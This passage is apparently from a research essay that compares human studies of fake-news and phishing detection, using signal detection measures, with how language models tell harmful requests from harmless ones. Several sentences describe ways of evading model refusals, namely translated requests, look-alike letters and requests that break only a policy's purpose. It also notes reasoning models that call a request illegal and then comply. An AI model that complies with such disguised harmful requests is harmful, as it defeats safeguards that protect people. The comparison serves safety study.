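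That explanation resembles mismatched generalization, in which a model understands a translated request but fails to apply what it learned about refusing in English. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the human effect is small and its cause is unsettled. A foreign language also doesn't always make people worse judges. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* describes an experiment in which people chose between two programmes against a deadly disease. Their choices depended less on whether the options were described as lives saved or as lives lost when they used a foreign language than when they used their own.

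### Telling false from true

Studies of euphemism and translation show that people can judge the same act differently, but not which judgement is correct. Judgements about whether a news headline is true can be checked. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked 1,012 people about real and fabricated political headlines from social media. In the main condition, as in Bago and De Neys's study of dilemmas, people gave a quick answer and then a considered one. They had seven seconds for the quick answer.

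After deliberating, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The improvement was the same whether or not a headline suited their politics, which counts against the theory that people use deliberation mainly to defend their own side. A separate group, who answered only once with no time limit, also did better than people giving quick first answers, so the improvement didn't depend on seeing each headline twice.

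A quick first answer can still impair people's judgment after they take time to think. In a pre-test with politically neutral headlines, people who had first answered quickly were still worse at telling true headlines from false ones after deliberating than people who had been free to think from the start.

If the researchers had used only false headlines, they could not have distinguished better recognition from general scepticism. Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, therefore recommend a measure they call truth discernment:

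discernment = belief in true headlines − belief in false headlines

Like the harm gap, discernment stays the same if both figures fall by the same amount.

A simple difference has a weakness, though, because it can shrink when someone becomes more cautious without becoming any worse at telling the two kinds apart. Signal detection theory separates ability from caution with

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

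where *H* is the share of bad items a person flags, *F* is the share of good items they flag, and *z* converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Someone who flags 69% of bad items and 31% of good ones has a *d*′ of 1 and a difference of 38 points. If they grow more suspicious and flag 93% and 69%, *d*′ is still 1 but the difference falls to 24 points.

The choice of measure can also matter for models. When Zhang and colleagues wrote requests in look-alike letters, Mistral's harm gap fell only from 0.37 to 0.28, but its *d*′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.0. The *d*′ values are rough because Mistral refused just one of the 100 harmless requests in plain text, but they suggest that the harm gap understated how much the letters impaired Mistral's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

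In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) had 760 people judge whether headlines were true, with or without a six-second limit. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it. Using signal detection, they found that time pressure made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but did not reliably change their overall tendency to call headlines true. Unlike Bago and colleagues, Sultan and colleagues found that time pressure lowered accuracy for both true and false headlines.

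Phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to steal money or passwords, are more like disguised requests because they are designed to deceive. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) had 224 people judge 18 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones. People who had five minutes for the whole task scored a *d*′ of 1.00, compared with 1.19 for people who worked at their own pace. For someone who favours neither answer, these scores correspond to about 69% and 72% correct. An earlier study also found that careful reading helped, but it used only phishing emails, so its participants might just have become more suspicious of all emails.

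Most people trusted fake FedEx, Amazon and PayPal emails that had the right logos and layout, and most distrusted two genuine emails that looked unprofessional. They seem to have relied partly on appearance, like a model that refuses a request because it contains alarming words.

Thinking longer doesn't always lead to a better decision. Among the 127 psychology students tested in *Cue Utilization, Phishing Feature and Phishing Email Detection*, those who spent longer on each email were better at identifying suspicious features but no better at detecting phishing. The students chose how long to spend, so the study can't show how more time would have affected any of them. Still, the result resembles the behavior of some reasoning models, which describe a request as illegal and then comply.

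All of these tasks tell people to look for fakes. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load* warns that knowing a study's purpose can make people more suspicious and analytical, and that half the emails in such tests are phishing, far more than in a normal inbox. A model answering an ordinary question gets no such warning. OpenAI's o3 failed on the engineering version of the pyrotechnics request because it never considered the policy, and an experiment that tells people to look for fake headlines can't measure that kind of failure.

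The proportion of fakes also affects how useful a given level of skill is. Participants in the email study caught 67% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 31% of the genuine ones. If one email in a hundred were phishing, about 2% of the emails they flagged would be real threats. Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so most of the requests refused by a model with the same skill would be ones it should have answered.

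### How far the comparison with models goes

People benefit from more time partly because it lets them finish reading. Bago and colleagues set their limit at the average reading time for a headline, so many participants would have had no time left to think. A model, however briefly it reasons, processes the whole request before it writes its first token, unless it can decode the request only step by step.

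When people judge a request, they can also draw on experience, advice and a personal stake that most models lack. An office worker who gets a strange email may remember last month's scam, ask a colleague, or worry about losing money. A model in a new conversation usually has only the text, and it has nothing of its own to lose. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people give different weight to someone's state of mind, such as whether they meant to do harm, depending on time pressure, the legal setting, and whether that person is a relative, a stranger or an outsider. Human judgement therefore offers no single standard for how much weight a model should give to a user's intent.

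A model's written reasoning may also serve a different purpose from human deliberation. A person can think silently and write a tidier account afterwards, whereas a model's chain of thought feeds into its answer, though that answer may be largely settled before the model writes its first word. Developers can also train a model to quote its policy in every chain of thought. This might make the model follow the letter of the rules more closely than people do, or less closely if the policy explains its aims.

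Researchers could test this by adapting the shoe experiment. They would give a model an invented policy with a stated purpose, send it requests that break the text, the purpose, both or neither, and vary how long it reasons. If longer reasoning made the model refuse more of the requests that break only the text and fewer of those that break only the purpose, it would be shifting the same way people do. Requests that break only the purpose would matter most for safety, because an attacker who knows the policy can write them deliberately.
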